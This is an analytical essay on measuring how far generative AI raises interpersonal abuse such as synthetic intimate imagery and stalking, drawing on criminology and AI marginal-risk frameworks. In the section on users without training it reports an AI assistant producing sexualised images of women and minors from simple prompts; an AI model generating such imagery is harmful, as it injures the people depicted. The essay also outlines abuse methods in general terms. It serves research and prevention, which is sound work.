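# Measuring how generative AI lowers skill barriers for interpersonal abuse

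## Who the low-skill offender is and what was possible before generative AI

Interpersonal abuse is harassment, stalking, coercive control, impersonation or sexual abuse that one person directs at a specific individual, usually someone the offender knows. Coercive control is a lasting pattern of intimidation, isolation and surveillance that an abuser uses to dominate a partner. None of this requires a computer, but *An Evidence Synthesis of Covert Online Strategies Regarding Intimate Partner Violence* (2020) records abusers adopting one technology after another, from caller ID and calling cards to GPS trackers and hidden cameras.

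Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, speech or video in response to a request. Since about 2022, almost anyone with a phone has been able to use it. A person with no technical training can make a fake nude photograph of a colleague, imitate an acquaintance, or ask for advice tailored to a particular victim. People worry that this lowers the skill barrier to abuse. How much abuse it adds depends on how high that barrier was before, which in turn depends on who the offenders are and what they could already do.

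### Forms of abuse and the parts that AI touches

Researchers usually call the digital side of interpersonal abuse "technology-facilitated abuse", which Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, define as the misuse of digital technologies to stalk, monitor, harass, threaten or control another person. Experts still disagree about what the term covers. Koukopoulos, Janickyj and Tanczer (2025), in *Defining and Conceptualizing Technology-Facilitated Abuse (“Tech Abuse”)*, questioned 316 academics, practitioners and policymakers in three rounds, and views still diverged at the end. The experts also had little familiarity with the existing instruments for measuring such abuse.

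*Characteristics of image-based sexual abuse recorded by police* (Sullivan and McAlister, 2025) defines image-based sexual abuse as taking or sharing an intimate image of a person without their consent, or threatening to do so, and includes deepfakes and digitally altered pictures. Synthetic intimate imagery is sexual or nude images, video or audio of a real person that someone made or altered with software without that person's consent. A nudify tool is an app, website or bot that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude.

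Offenders can use AI for more than making images. They can impersonate someone with a cloned voice, and they can use chatbots to draft threats, pleas and fake profiles or to answer questions. AI search can gather scattered information about a person's address, job and habits. Agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision, could in principle continue a harassment campaign without much effort from the offender.

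A good deal of abuse requires no generative AI, such as smashing a phone or frightening a partner into giving up a password. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, compiled 17 types of such abuse and 28 means of committing it from earlier research. The means include smartphones, passwords, shared phone plans, tracking tags and spyware, but not chatbots or image generators. Much of that research predates the new tools, so their absence is weak evidence about current use, but the list gives an idea of how much abusers could do without them.

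### An offender with ordinary skills

A low-skill offender is someone who can use ordinary apps and websites but cannot write code, edit images well or run specialist software. The fullest description of such offenders comes from research on intimate partner violence, meaning controlling, threatening or violent behaviour between current or former partners. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) catalogued 27 kinds of attack. It drew on 11 focus groups with 39 survivors in New York City and interviews with 50 professionals who work with survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Most of the attacks participants described took only basic computing skills, though participants often feared that the abuser was a sophisticated hacker. The abuser typically guessed a password, set up a fake profile, sent a message or already owned the account.

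Freed and colleagues call the low-skill abuser a "UI-bound adversary", after the user interface, the screens and buttons that every user sees. The abuser logs in with the right password, or makes the victim log in, and then does only what the menus allow. Even the more advanced attacks came ready-made from an app store or a web search. The researchers heard 47 accounts of abusers who tracked a victim's device through location services, including those meant for finding lost phones or for use by parents. Fifteen participants suspected spyware, but the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases.

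Abusers' own accounts support this. Bellini (2024), in *Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse*, pooled seven studies from 2018 to 2021, covering 152 abusive partners in behaviour-change programmes. Participants most often disclosed sending hurtful or threatening messages (56 disclosures), followed by breaking devices (43) and monitoring (27). Some boasted of abilities they almost certainly lacked; one said he could steer the "Wi-Fi waves" in the house. Only two disclosures involved sharing intimate images, and one involved impersonation. The true numbers are probably higher, because those who admitted to these acts were always embarrassed or ashamed.

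Neither sample represents abusers in general. The survivors Freed and colleagues studied were all women, and nearly all had left the abuser. A highly skilled abuser might also leave no signs that a victim would notice. Still, victims and offenders describe much the same behaviour, and very little of it requires expertise.

### What the offender has instead of skill

Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, explain why abusers need so little skill. People who live together can read each other's screens and pick up each other's phones. In one published incident, a woman unlocked her husband's phone using his hand while he slept. One of them often has authority over the other's devices because they pay the bill or set up the household's equipment. They also know the answers to each other's security questions, such as the name of a pet or first school. Hutchings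 (2026), in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*, points out that the abuser is often the account's administrator and uses its features as designed. Victims may also have shared their passwords long before the abuse started. In Freed and colleagues' study, 28 participants described victims who had done so as a sign of trust while the relationship was good.

Time also matters. Schneier recalls opening a combination padlock at home as a child by trying one number after another. Ten thousand combinations may deter a burglar, who can try next door, but not a bored child with a free day. A stalker is like the child in having a fixed target and being able to keep trying the next day.

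Two imagined offenders will recur in what follows. One is a pupil who targets a classmate. He has a phone, her photographs from social media and a group chat that will laugh, but no way into her accounts. The other is a former partner who stalks. He knows her passwords or can guess them, shares friends and perhaps children and a phone contract with her, and is angry that she left. (Either offender could be a woman and either victim a man.)

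The pupil and the former partner both have counterparts in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with ten perpetrators and fifteen victims in Australia. One woman said that a male classmate had made fake sexual imagery of her partly to get a laugh from his friends. Another said that her partner had used fakes to humiliate her in front of her family as she was leaving him. All the interviewees were adults, as were the survivors in New York, so the research describes the former partner much better than the pupil.

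### How organised offenders differ

Four victims in the Australian interviews were targets of sextortion. Someone they had met online threatened to send fake sexual images of them to their contacts unless they paid. For this kind of offender, any victim will do. By contrast, a man who put fake sexual images of his former partner on dating apps wanted revenge for a break-up, and he told the interviewer that he would not have done it to just anyone. Other perpetrators cited curiosity or their friends' approval, and none mentioned money.

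Offenders with many targets also have more reason to learn a technique. An organised group that defrauds or extorts hundreds of people can spend weeks mastering one, or hire someone who knows it, because it will use the technique repeatedly. A pupil targeting one classmate doesn't have that reason, so a skill barrier that the group would work to overcome might stop him altogether. Removing the barrier should therefore matter more to him than to the group.

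Security research has mostly focused on organised attackers. Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 analyses of smart-home security that covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat, but domestic abusers were almost entirely missing. Bellini similarly complains that designers of defences against phishing and fraud mainly have financially motivated attackers in mind. Such defences work by making attacks unprofitable. Levy and Schneier argue that this reasoning can fail when the attacker acts out of jealousy, obsession or a wish for control.

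The risk of being caught seems to deter these offenders more than effort or expense does. The man with the fake dating profiles avoided any photograph that someone could trace to him. Another perpetrator sent altered images of his former partner to chat groups of up to 50 people. He considered pornography sites too but held back. Many victims in Freed and colleagues' study sought court orders, and abusers often responded by switching to services that hid their numbers. Offenders' motives can also be short-lived. Hutchings stresses that offending can start and stop with a person's circumstances, and that the end of a relationship can set it off. A method that takes a month to learn is therefore little use to someone whose anger lasts a week.

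### The older means

The baseline is what the same person could and would have done without the AI system, using whatever else was available. For the former partner, this baseline includes nearly everything above, plus commercial spyware, which sellers often present as software for parents or employers. Fake accounts are free, and eighteen of Freed and colleagues' participants reported abusers who used them to intimidate victims anonymously. Other participants described false advertisements that offered sex in the victim's name, and one woman had more than 25 strangers a night come to her door.

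He could also get tailored advice. Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020), in *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, collected more than 200,000 posts from five public forums, the oldest of which went back to 2005. Two of the forums were almost entirely advertising for spyware. The researchers read 250 threads from each of the other three, which were for people worried about infidelity. Someone would describe a suspicion, and other members would explain how to monitor the partner or recommend a private investigator. Between 32% and 38% of the threads about surveillance escalated, meaning that the conversation helped the would-be attacker. In some others, members talked the person out of it.

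The pupil had fewer options. The crudest method was to pass off a stranger's nude picture as the victim's, which some of the abusers in New York did. Manual photo editing gave better results but required practice, so people without the skill asked others to do it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes a message board whose users have long made sexual fakes for strangers on request, at first with photo-editing software and later with AI. In the study's recent sample, 86.1% of posts were requests of this kind, and most of the targets appeared to be private individuals. There is less evidence about people paying for fakes. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counts 320 paid requests for deepfakes on one site, 289 of women and 31 of men, but only 24 were for explicit material, and the site dates from the AI period.

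Face-swap software arrived between the two periods. A Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces in late 2017, and by mid-January 2018 other users had built an easy-to-use application for making them, according to Vice's *Deepfakes were created as a way to own women's bodies*. Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018) reported that within weeks people were using it on women they knew. The user still needed a large set of photographs of the victim, a video of someone who looked like her, and a good deal of computing power. Reddit banned the forum that February, and many members moved to a specialised site. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes such communities as places where beginners learn from experienced users.

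Two years later, most of that work was no longer needed. Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) described a free bot on the messaging service Telegram that produced fake nudes of women and ran on a phone. Users sent in a photograph and got the result within minutes, and 63% of those who answered a poll said they were mainly interested in women they knew in real life, according to The Independent's *Naked ‘deepfake’ photos of thousands of women shared online* (2020).

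This makes "before generative AI" ambiguous, because the face-swap application and the bot already generated images by machine learning years before the general-purpose systems that most people now call generative AI. In 2016 a pupil needed editing skill or a helper, but in 2021 a pupil needed only to have heard of the bot. Any estimate of what AI adds will be much larger against the 2016 baseline than against the 2021 one, so researchers have to state which they use.

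### What changes for a user with no training

With a current image generator, the user needs only one photograph and perhaps a few words, with no editing skill or help from another person. One of the Australian perpetrators said he had found a website through Google and put the picture in, and "it kind of generates itself"; another was surprised, and rather frightened, by how easy it was. Nurse and Sugiura (2026) report in The Conversation that in January 2026 users of a mainstream AI assistant made sexualised pictures of women and minors with simple prompts. Privacy may matter as much as ease. A pupil who once had to ask a stranger for a fake risked delay, refusal or exposure, and now he need not ask anyone. Similarly, a chatbot gives advice immediately and in private, and answers follow-up questions about the particular victim. It may also refuse, just as some forum members tried to dissuade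 people who asked for help. The gain over a forum is easy to exaggerate, because the busiest one that Tseng and colleagues studied received a new post every 15 minutes on average. A former partner who already has the password and the phone contract may therefore gain little for surveillance, while the pupil gets a picture that he could not have made himself in 2016.

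## Marginal uplift as a quantity that can be estimated

The pupil seems to gain more from AI than the former partner does, but saying how much more requires a measure. Marginal uplift is the difference between what happens with an AI system and the baseline, which is what would happen without it given the same people, motives, victims and older tools. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because if the pupil makes a fake nude of his classmate, no record can show whether he would otherwise have asked a stranger for one, spread a rumour or lost interest. Researchers have to estimate the unobserved outcome from similar people, places or periods.

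The previous year's figures are a poor estimate of how much abuse would have occurred without the tool. Between years, victims may become more willing to report abuse, police may change how they record it, and schools may ban phones. A rise in recorded abuse after a tool's launch therefore combines the tool's effect with the effects of other changes.

### Marginal risk and intimate imagery

Much of the thinking about such comparisons comes from a debate over open foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defined the marginal risk of these models as the extra risk from deliberate misuse beyond that of closed models or older technology, such as web search. A model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens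 and still add little marginal risk, because the same information is already on the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing a misuse. The analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of what the models add to the risk, judges how easily society could defend against the addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies of different misuses against these steps, and only the one on child sexual abuse material was complete. The study on intimate imagery showed that sites offering fakes had tens of millions of visitors and linked the sites' growth to open models, but it did not compare those models with Photoshop or face-swap software.

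Kapoor and colleagues then made preliminary assessments of two misuses. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had automated tools for this, there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for digitally altered intimate imagery, because people with no expertise could now make sexual images of a specific person on a phone or laptop, far more easily than with Photoshop, and this had already caused harm in several cases. Defence also looked hard, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

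This supports the worry about low-skill offenders, but it is a judgement. Kapoor and colleagues did not estimate how many of the people making these images would have got a fake some other way. The gain in ease also depends heavily on using Photoshop as the comparison. It is much smaller when compared with the 2020 Telegram bot, which they list among the existing risks.

Assessments like these also go out of date, as the one on vulnerabilities already has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI system that, on its own, found 77% of the vulnerabilities that competition organisers had planted in real software.

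### Which baseline

NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, built its 2024 report on open models around marginal risk. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from open models already in circulation.

Estimates of marginal uplift for intimate imagery will almost always be low if they count only what a new model adds to those already in circulation. If one of ten interchangeable nudify tools closes, its users move to the other nine and the amount of abuse doesn't change, so each tool's marginal uplift is zero. But if none of the ten had ever existed, most of the fakes might not exist either. A regulator deciding whether to act against one tool needs to compare it with the other nine, but measuring how much abuse AI has added requires a comparison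 with a world that has none of them.

The same difficulty arises over time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which each new model adds only slightly to the risk from the previous one, and the total becomes unacceptable without anyone having approved it. Developers make this more likely by choosing different baselines, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found to include human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and their competitors' models. NTIA itself cautions that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

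Official definitions can exclude the relevant tools. The NTIA report covered "dual-use" models, which by its definition have at least 10 billion parameters. According to NTIA's *policy approaches*, people make synthetic intimate imagery with models well below that size.

An estimate of how much interpersonal abuse AI adds should use a baseline that excludes generative AI but includes everything else the offender could use at a stated date. If that date is 2021, the baseline includes the bot, and the estimate covers only what later tools added.

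### Competing meanings of "uplift"

Researchers often call studies of marginal risk "uplift studies", but they do not agree on what uplift means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the conflicting uses. It reports that the research organisation RAND means any increase in human performance from access to AI, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) means help for bad actors with harmful real-world tasks. The AI company Anthropic applies the word mainly to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without defining how to measure it. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human user. In machine learning, "uplift modelling" is a separate technique for predicting which individuals will respond most to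 a treatment.

The guidelines recommend the term "treatment effect" over "uplift" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. A measure of marginal uplift in abuse has to allow for a negative result, since a chatbot that refuses to help, or persuades an angry man to leave his former partner alone, could reduce abuse below the baseline.

The effect of offering people access to a tool differs from its effect on those who use it. Suppose a nudify tool makes its users ten times as likely to abuse someone, but only one pupil in a hundred opens it. The effect on users is large, but the effect across the school may be small. Claims that AI lowers skill barriers are usually about users, while claims that it increases abuse are about the whole school.

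In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define uplift as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack, relative to using public tools alone. They gave participants an attacker's life story, motives and target, and asked for a plan. The definition leaves out whether access to AI makes more people want to try, and a study of this kind cannot measure that because everyone in it attempts the task.

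In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) state that uplift "is not well defined". They distinguish knowing how to do something from being able to do it, and note that a trial cannot detect uplift if most people without AI succeed anyway. A trial of breaking into a partner's accounts would probably have that problem, since someone who already knows the password needs no help.

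One remedy is to write out the whole comparison using the guidelines' template, which names the population, the kind of access, the outcome, the alternative and the period. For the pupil, it might read: "Among secondary school pupils, the availability of nudify tools changed the number who made a fake nude of a classmate by a certain amount over one school year, compared with photo editing and requests to strangers." No ethical trial could assign pupils to such tools, so the evidence has to come from other sources, but the sentence at least specifies which effect to estimate.

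### From motive to offence

The number of offences in a given period breaks down as follows:

*offences = people with a motive × attempt rate × success rate × offences per successful offender − offences displaced from other forms of abuse*

The attempt rate is the share of people with a motive who try to commit the abuse in that period. The success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended result. Marginal uplift is the value of this expression with AI minus its value without it.

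*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks down cybercrime risk in a similar way, multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches in a year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. The paper separates "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. Across its nine scenarios, all four quantities contributed to the estimated increase in risk, and none dominated. The estimates are expectations from experts and from language models playing experts, not measurements of actual attacks.

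To see why the breakdown matters, suppose 20,000 people have a motive to make synthetic intimate imagery of someone they know, and each one who succeeds commits one offence.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a motive | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 |
| Attempt rate | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Attempts | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Success rate | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| Offences | 400 | 3,600 | 9 |

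Suppose AI raises the number of people who attempt an offence from 1,000 to 4,000, and the share who succeed from 40% to 90%. Offences rise from 400 to 3,600, which is a factor of 4 from more people trying multiplied by a factor of 2.25 from more of them succeeding. A trial that tells every participant to attempt a harmless equivalent of the task, half of them with AI, could measure the second factor correctly. It could not measure the first, because everyone in both groups is told to try. Anyone who applied the trial's result to the original 1,000 attempts would predict 900 offences instead of 3,600.

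Some published models make the same assumption. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines uplift as the difference in annual risk with and without an AI assistant, and keeps the number of attempts per year fixed. A fixed number may be reasonable for making a dangerous pathogen, which few people want to do. It is much less reasonable for a pupil who would try something if it took two minutes but not if it took two weeks.

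Even the 2.25 depends on who takes part. The 40% in the example is the success rate of people who chose to try with the older tools, and they were probably better at photo editing than those who did not try. A trial that recruits people at random might find that only 15% succeed without AI. If 90% succeeded with it, the measured improvement would be sixfold. Trials can therefore overstate the change in the success rate and miss the change in the attempt rate.

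The number of people with a motive may also change. Some of the Australian perpetrators acted out of curiosity, and a tool that a friend shares may create new interest. Murray and colleagues found that their nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed one. People with a motive for interpersonal abuse are even harder to count, since most of them never act. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people in surveys whether they have made such an image, which measures the product of the first three terms.

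Offences per successful offender could also rise. Someone who can edit a picture in a minute rather than an evening might target a whole class instead of stopping at one person. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) identifies easy repetition as the distinctive risk of generative AI, because offenders can alter an image and post it again after a platform has removed it. If each successful offender with AI targeted three people instead of one, the 3,600 offences would become 10,800. A researcher therefore has to decide whether an offence means an image, a victim or an episode, and use the same definition with and without AI.

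### Displacement and severity

Displacement usually means that a blocked offender moves to another tool, target, place or kind of abuse. A new tool can also cause this shift by attracting offenders. For example, a pupil who would have spread a rumour about a classmate may make a fake nude of them instead, which raises the count of synthetic images but not the number of classmates abused.

In the example, AI produces 3,200 extra offences. If 500 of them replace other abuse by the same people, interpersonal abuse rises by 2,700, but a service that helps victims remove images still faces 3,200 more cases. The launch and withdrawal of tools provide some evidence of how common such replacement is.

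It is better to report the number of offences and describe their severity separately than to combine the two in one figure. Risk managers normally multiply the likelihood of harm by its severity, and Murray and colleagues can do so because they measure damage in money. The harm to a humiliated pupil or a stalked woman has no comparable unit, and multiplying by an invented score would hide whether AI had caused more offences or worse ones. The 500 replaced offences cancel out in the count, but a realistic fake that circulates for years may do more damage than the rumour it replaced. A fake picture may do less damage if everyone in the group chat knows that it isn't real, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that some synthetic material does harm even when viewers recognise it. AI could also make the former partner's impersonations more convincing without adding any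 offences.

### Ratios, differences and catastrophes

AI's effect in the example can be stated as a ninefold increase in offences or as 3,200 additional offences. The ratio describes how strongly AI affects the offence rate, but it depends heavily on the starting point. A rise from 1 to 9 is also ninefold, while a 10% rise in a kind of harassment that occurs 100,000 times a year adds 10,000 offences, about three times as many as in the example. The absolute difference is the better guide to how many people AI has harmed, and the ratio helps researchers work out the mechanism. Reports that quote a ratio should also give the baseline count.

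Catastrophic misuse requires different measures. Suppose the chance that a novice starts an epidemic is one in a million each year, and AI triples it. The average wait falls from a million years to about 333,000, a change that nobody could detect by counting incidents. It could still matter enormously, because a single epidemic might kill millions. Researchers therefore test what novices can do with AI before anything happens, and regulators of other dangerous technologies limit the probability itself. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

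AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger precautions. These suit rare disasters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) names cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control over AI as areas that need such thresholds. Gupta and colleagues consider only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. A pupil who abuses one victim falls far below any such threshold, even if many pupils do the same.

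We would also learn little about synthetic intimate imagery from a threshold, since a novice could already make it with the bot in 2020. How many people do so is still an open question. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harm that builds up through many separate uses, with no single event that shows its full extent. The natural measures of such harm are prevalence (the share of people affected in a stated period) and incidence (the number of new events in that period). Both require large samples of ordinary people, which a laboratory trial with a few dozen volunteers cannot provide.

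### The argument to be tested

The case that AI increases interpersonal abuse by lowering skill barriers rests on four premises:

1. Lack of skill held back some people who had a motive.
2. Generative AI removes that barrier.
3. Those people find the tools and use them.
4. The resulting abuse is additional to what would have happened anyway.

Each of these is true of some people and not others, and the uplift depends on how many people fit all four. In the example, 19,000 people do not attempt the abuse without AI, and 3,000 of them, about one in six, attempt it with AI. The effect can therefore be large even if most people are never tempted.

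The strongest objection to the premise about skill is that something else was holding people back. Most of the attacks in Freed and colleagues' study required only basic computing, and the perpetrators in Australia worried about being traced, not about their technique. People who wanted a fake and could not make one could ask on a message board. If fear, conscience or indifference explains why the 19,000 did nothing, an easier tool changes little. The objection is persuasive for the former partner but weaker for the pupil, because asking a stranger for a fake was itself risky, so his lack of skill added to his fear of exposure. Settling the matter would require asking people with a motive why they did not act, which hardly anyone does.

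A sceptic can object that AI removes only one of several barriers. To abuse someone with a fake image, an offender needs a photograph, a convincing picture and a way to share it. Suppose that, in the example, offenders without AI succeeded in making the picture four times in nine, and in everything else nine times in ten. Multiplying the two gives the original success rate of 40%. A perfect image generator would raise it only to 90%, because the other steps are as hard as before. Those steps are easy for images, because the pupil already has the photographs and the group chat. For stalking, the hard part may be getting hold of a device or an account, which a chatbot's advice cannot supply.

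Not everyone who can get a tool will use it, and those who seek one out may be the most determined, and so the most likely to have managed without it. In that case the tools would provide little marginal uplift even if they had many users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that many tools are free or cheap, require no technical expertise and allow anonymous use, which makes it easier for less determined people to take part. But this is evidence about access, and to establish that the new users would otherwise have done nothing, researchers need evidence about the users themselves, such as whether they had ever tried to make or obtain a fake before.

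One objection is that the abuse is not additional, because a person who wants to hurt someone will find a way. A man who wants to humiliate a former partner can already send messages, spread rumours or post false advertisements, so synthetic images may only change the form his abuse takes. This objection cannot be tested with recorded cases, because they include the new abuse but not the abuse it replaced. However, nearly all of the new abuse would have to replace other abuse to defeat the argument outright. If half of the 3,200 extra offences in the example did so, the net rise would still be 1,600, four times the original number of offences.

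## Criminological theories of opportunity and what they predict

For most of the twentieth century, criminologists broadly accepted that a person who wants to hurt someone will find a way. They studied why some people become offenders and paid little attention to opportunities to offend. The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland, whom many regard as the father of criminology, wrote in 1947 that providing an opportunity was "perhaps the least important" way a situation affects crime.

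British government researchers began to dispute this in the 1970s. One of them, Clarke, recalls in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* (2012) that a reviewer of their 1976 report predicted that the idea of opportunity as a cause of crime "won't catch on". In criminology, opportunity means the features of a situation that make an offence possible, easy, rewarding or safe for the offender. If opportunity only determines when and where an offence happens, blocking it in one place will move the offence elsewhere. If it is a cause of crime, blocking it will prevent some offences altogether, and by the same reasoning a tool that makes abuse easier will lead to abuse that would not otherwise have happened.

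### Where skill enters the theories

According to the routine activity theory that Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979, a crime requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet in the absence of a capable guardian, meaning anyone whose presence would prevent it. Burglary can therefore rise without more would-be burglars, because more people go out to work and leave their homes empty. Cohen and Felson required an offender to have the ability to commit the crime as well as the inclination, so on this view AI turns some people who were inclined but unable into offenders. The theory fits a pupil who uses his phone to abuse others well, because no teacher sees what he does on it. It is a weaker fit for an abusive former partner, since he is the person who would normally have guarded the victim's home and devices.

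The rational choice perspective concerns the offender's decision. *Modeling Offenders' Decisions* (Clarke and Cornish, 1985) examines what models of decision-making imply for crime control. It assumes that offenders seek some benefit and weigh it against the drawbacks, often hastily and with poor information. *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) adds the idea of "choice-structuring properties", the features of a crime that make it attractive or feasible for a particular person. Expertise is one of these, along with the risks, the rewards, the equipment and the need for accomplices.

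A simplified version of the decision is that a person attempts the offence when

*reward > effort + cost of acquiring the skill + expected punishment + guilt*

where expected punishment is the chance of being caught multiplied by how bad the consequences would be. Suppose that for the pupil, in arbitrary units, the reward is 10, effort is 1, skill is 6, expected punishment is 4 and guilt is 1. The costs add up to 12, so he does nothing. A tool that removes the cost of skill brings them down to 6, and he goes ahead. But if the school then makes it likelier that he will be caught, and expected punishment rises from 4 to 9, the costs come to 11 and he stops again. A classmate whose guilt is 12 would not do it with any tool. For the former partner who already knows the password, the cost of skill was zero to begin with, so removing it makes no difference.

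Situational crime prevention tries to make crime less attractive without changing the offender's character. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, list 25 techniques in five groups: increasing the effort, increasing the risk, reducing the reward, reducing provocation and removing excuses. They revised the list in response to the psychologist Richard Wortley, who had described how people talk themselves out of guilt by playing down the harm, denying responsibility or blaming the victim. People who make synthetic intimate imagery may have another excuse, that the picture isn't real and so nobody was hurt. If some offenders reason this way, AI increases abuse partly by reducing guilt, and a study that measured only skill would miss this effect.

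Ekblom and Tilley (2000), in *Going equipped. Criminology, situational crime prevention and the resourceful offender*, included the offender's abilities in their definition of opportunity. They argued that offenders can exploit a potential opportunity only if they have the resources to do so, and that explaining patterns of crime requires examining how those resources are distributed and how technology changes them. An unlocked car is no opportunity for someone who cannot drive. A pupil with a classmate's photograph from social media had little opportunity to make a fake nude in 2016, but by 2021 the photograph was enough, although the classmate had done nothing differently. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 34*, part of a manual for crime analysts, calls tools that extend an offender's abilities "physical facilitators". One of its examples is the telephone, which made obscene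 calls possible.

### Scripts for two kinds of abuse

Splitting an offence into steps helps to show how much a tool changes. Cornish borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). People know what to do in a restaurant because they have learned a sequence: enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave. A crime script is the equivalent sequence for a particular offence, from preparation through the main act to the aftermath, and the offender can fail at any step.

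The scripts below are deliberately general. They describe a pupil who wants to amuse his friends and a former partner who still has some access to the victim's accounts.

| Stage | Pupil: synthetic image abuse | What AI changes | Former partner: stalking | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Chooses a classmate and finds a photograph | Little | Learns where she is and whom she sees | Shortens searches of public information |
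| Access | Needs none beyond the photograph | Nothing | Uses a known password or a shared account | Little |
| Main act | Makes the fake picture | Shortens it greatly | Watches, sends messages, turns up | Shortens the writing only |
| Sharing | Shows it to the group chat | Little | Tells friends or relatives his version | Shortens the writing only |
| Aftermath | Faces the victim, the school or the police | Little | Faces blocked accounts or a court order | Offers advice, but the penalties remain |

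AI shortens only one stage for the pupil, but he could not complete that stage without it. It shortens parts of several stages for the former partner, though none of them was stopping him. Counting the steps that AI shortens would therefore wrongly suggest that it increases the former partner's offence more than the pupil's.

Cornish also describes people acquiring a skill by learning facts, or "knowing that", and turning them into "knowing how" through practice. An image generator removes the need for either because it carries out the step itself. A chatbot supplies facts that the user still has to act on, which is a reason to expect advice to lower skill barriers less than automation does. But Cornish also thinks that beginners' scripts are "relatively poorly articulated", while experienced offenders have alternatives ready when something goes wrong. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions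 could supply some of those alternatives.

Scripts can mislead if they are too broad. Cornish warns against generalising before collecting detailed cases, and wants a separate script for each motive and setting. Unlike the stalker in the table, one whose victim has moved away and changed her number has lost the access that made skill unnecessary, so help with searching might matter a good deal to him.

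### Evidence that ease changes behaviour

The best-known evidence comes from suicide, which is not a casual act. In the 1950s, the gas that British homes used for cooking and heating contained carbon monoxide, and people used it in about half of all suicides in England and Wales. To save money, the industry switched from making gas from coal to making it from oil, and later to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew studied the consequences in 1988. Clarke reproduces annual figures from that study, including those below. The last column is total suicides minus gas suicides.

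| Year | All suicides | Domestic gas | All other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1970 | 3,940 | 511 | 3,429 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

Suicides fell by 26% between 1958 and 1977. Clarke gives the figure as 35%, which is the fall from the peak in 1963 to the low point in 1975. The choice of dates matters even more for estimating displacement to other methods. Between 1963 and 1975, gas suicides fell by 2,345 and suicides by other methods rose by 324. Even if all 324 people would otherwise have used gas, about 86% of the fall in gas suicides was a real reduction. Over the whole period, suicides by other methods rose by 1,275, nearly half the fall in gas suicides. However, more than half of that rise had occurred by 1963, when gas suicides had fallen by only 269, so most of the early rise must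 have had a cause other than displacement.

A causal reading is persuasive because gas suicides fell year by year along with the carbon monoxide content of the gas, while suicide was rising in most other European countries. In *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, Kreitman (1976) had already found the same fall in gas suicides among men and women of every age group, in Scotland as well as in England and Wales.

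But total suicides rose in Scotland and the Netherlands after the gas there became safer. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, asked whether an unrelated increase at the same time could have hidden the benefit. It could have, but this explanation is hard to refute because any disappointing total can be attributed to an unrelated increase. The English and Welsh figures remain strong evidence that even people with a very serious purpose do not always turn to another method, though how often they do is less certain.

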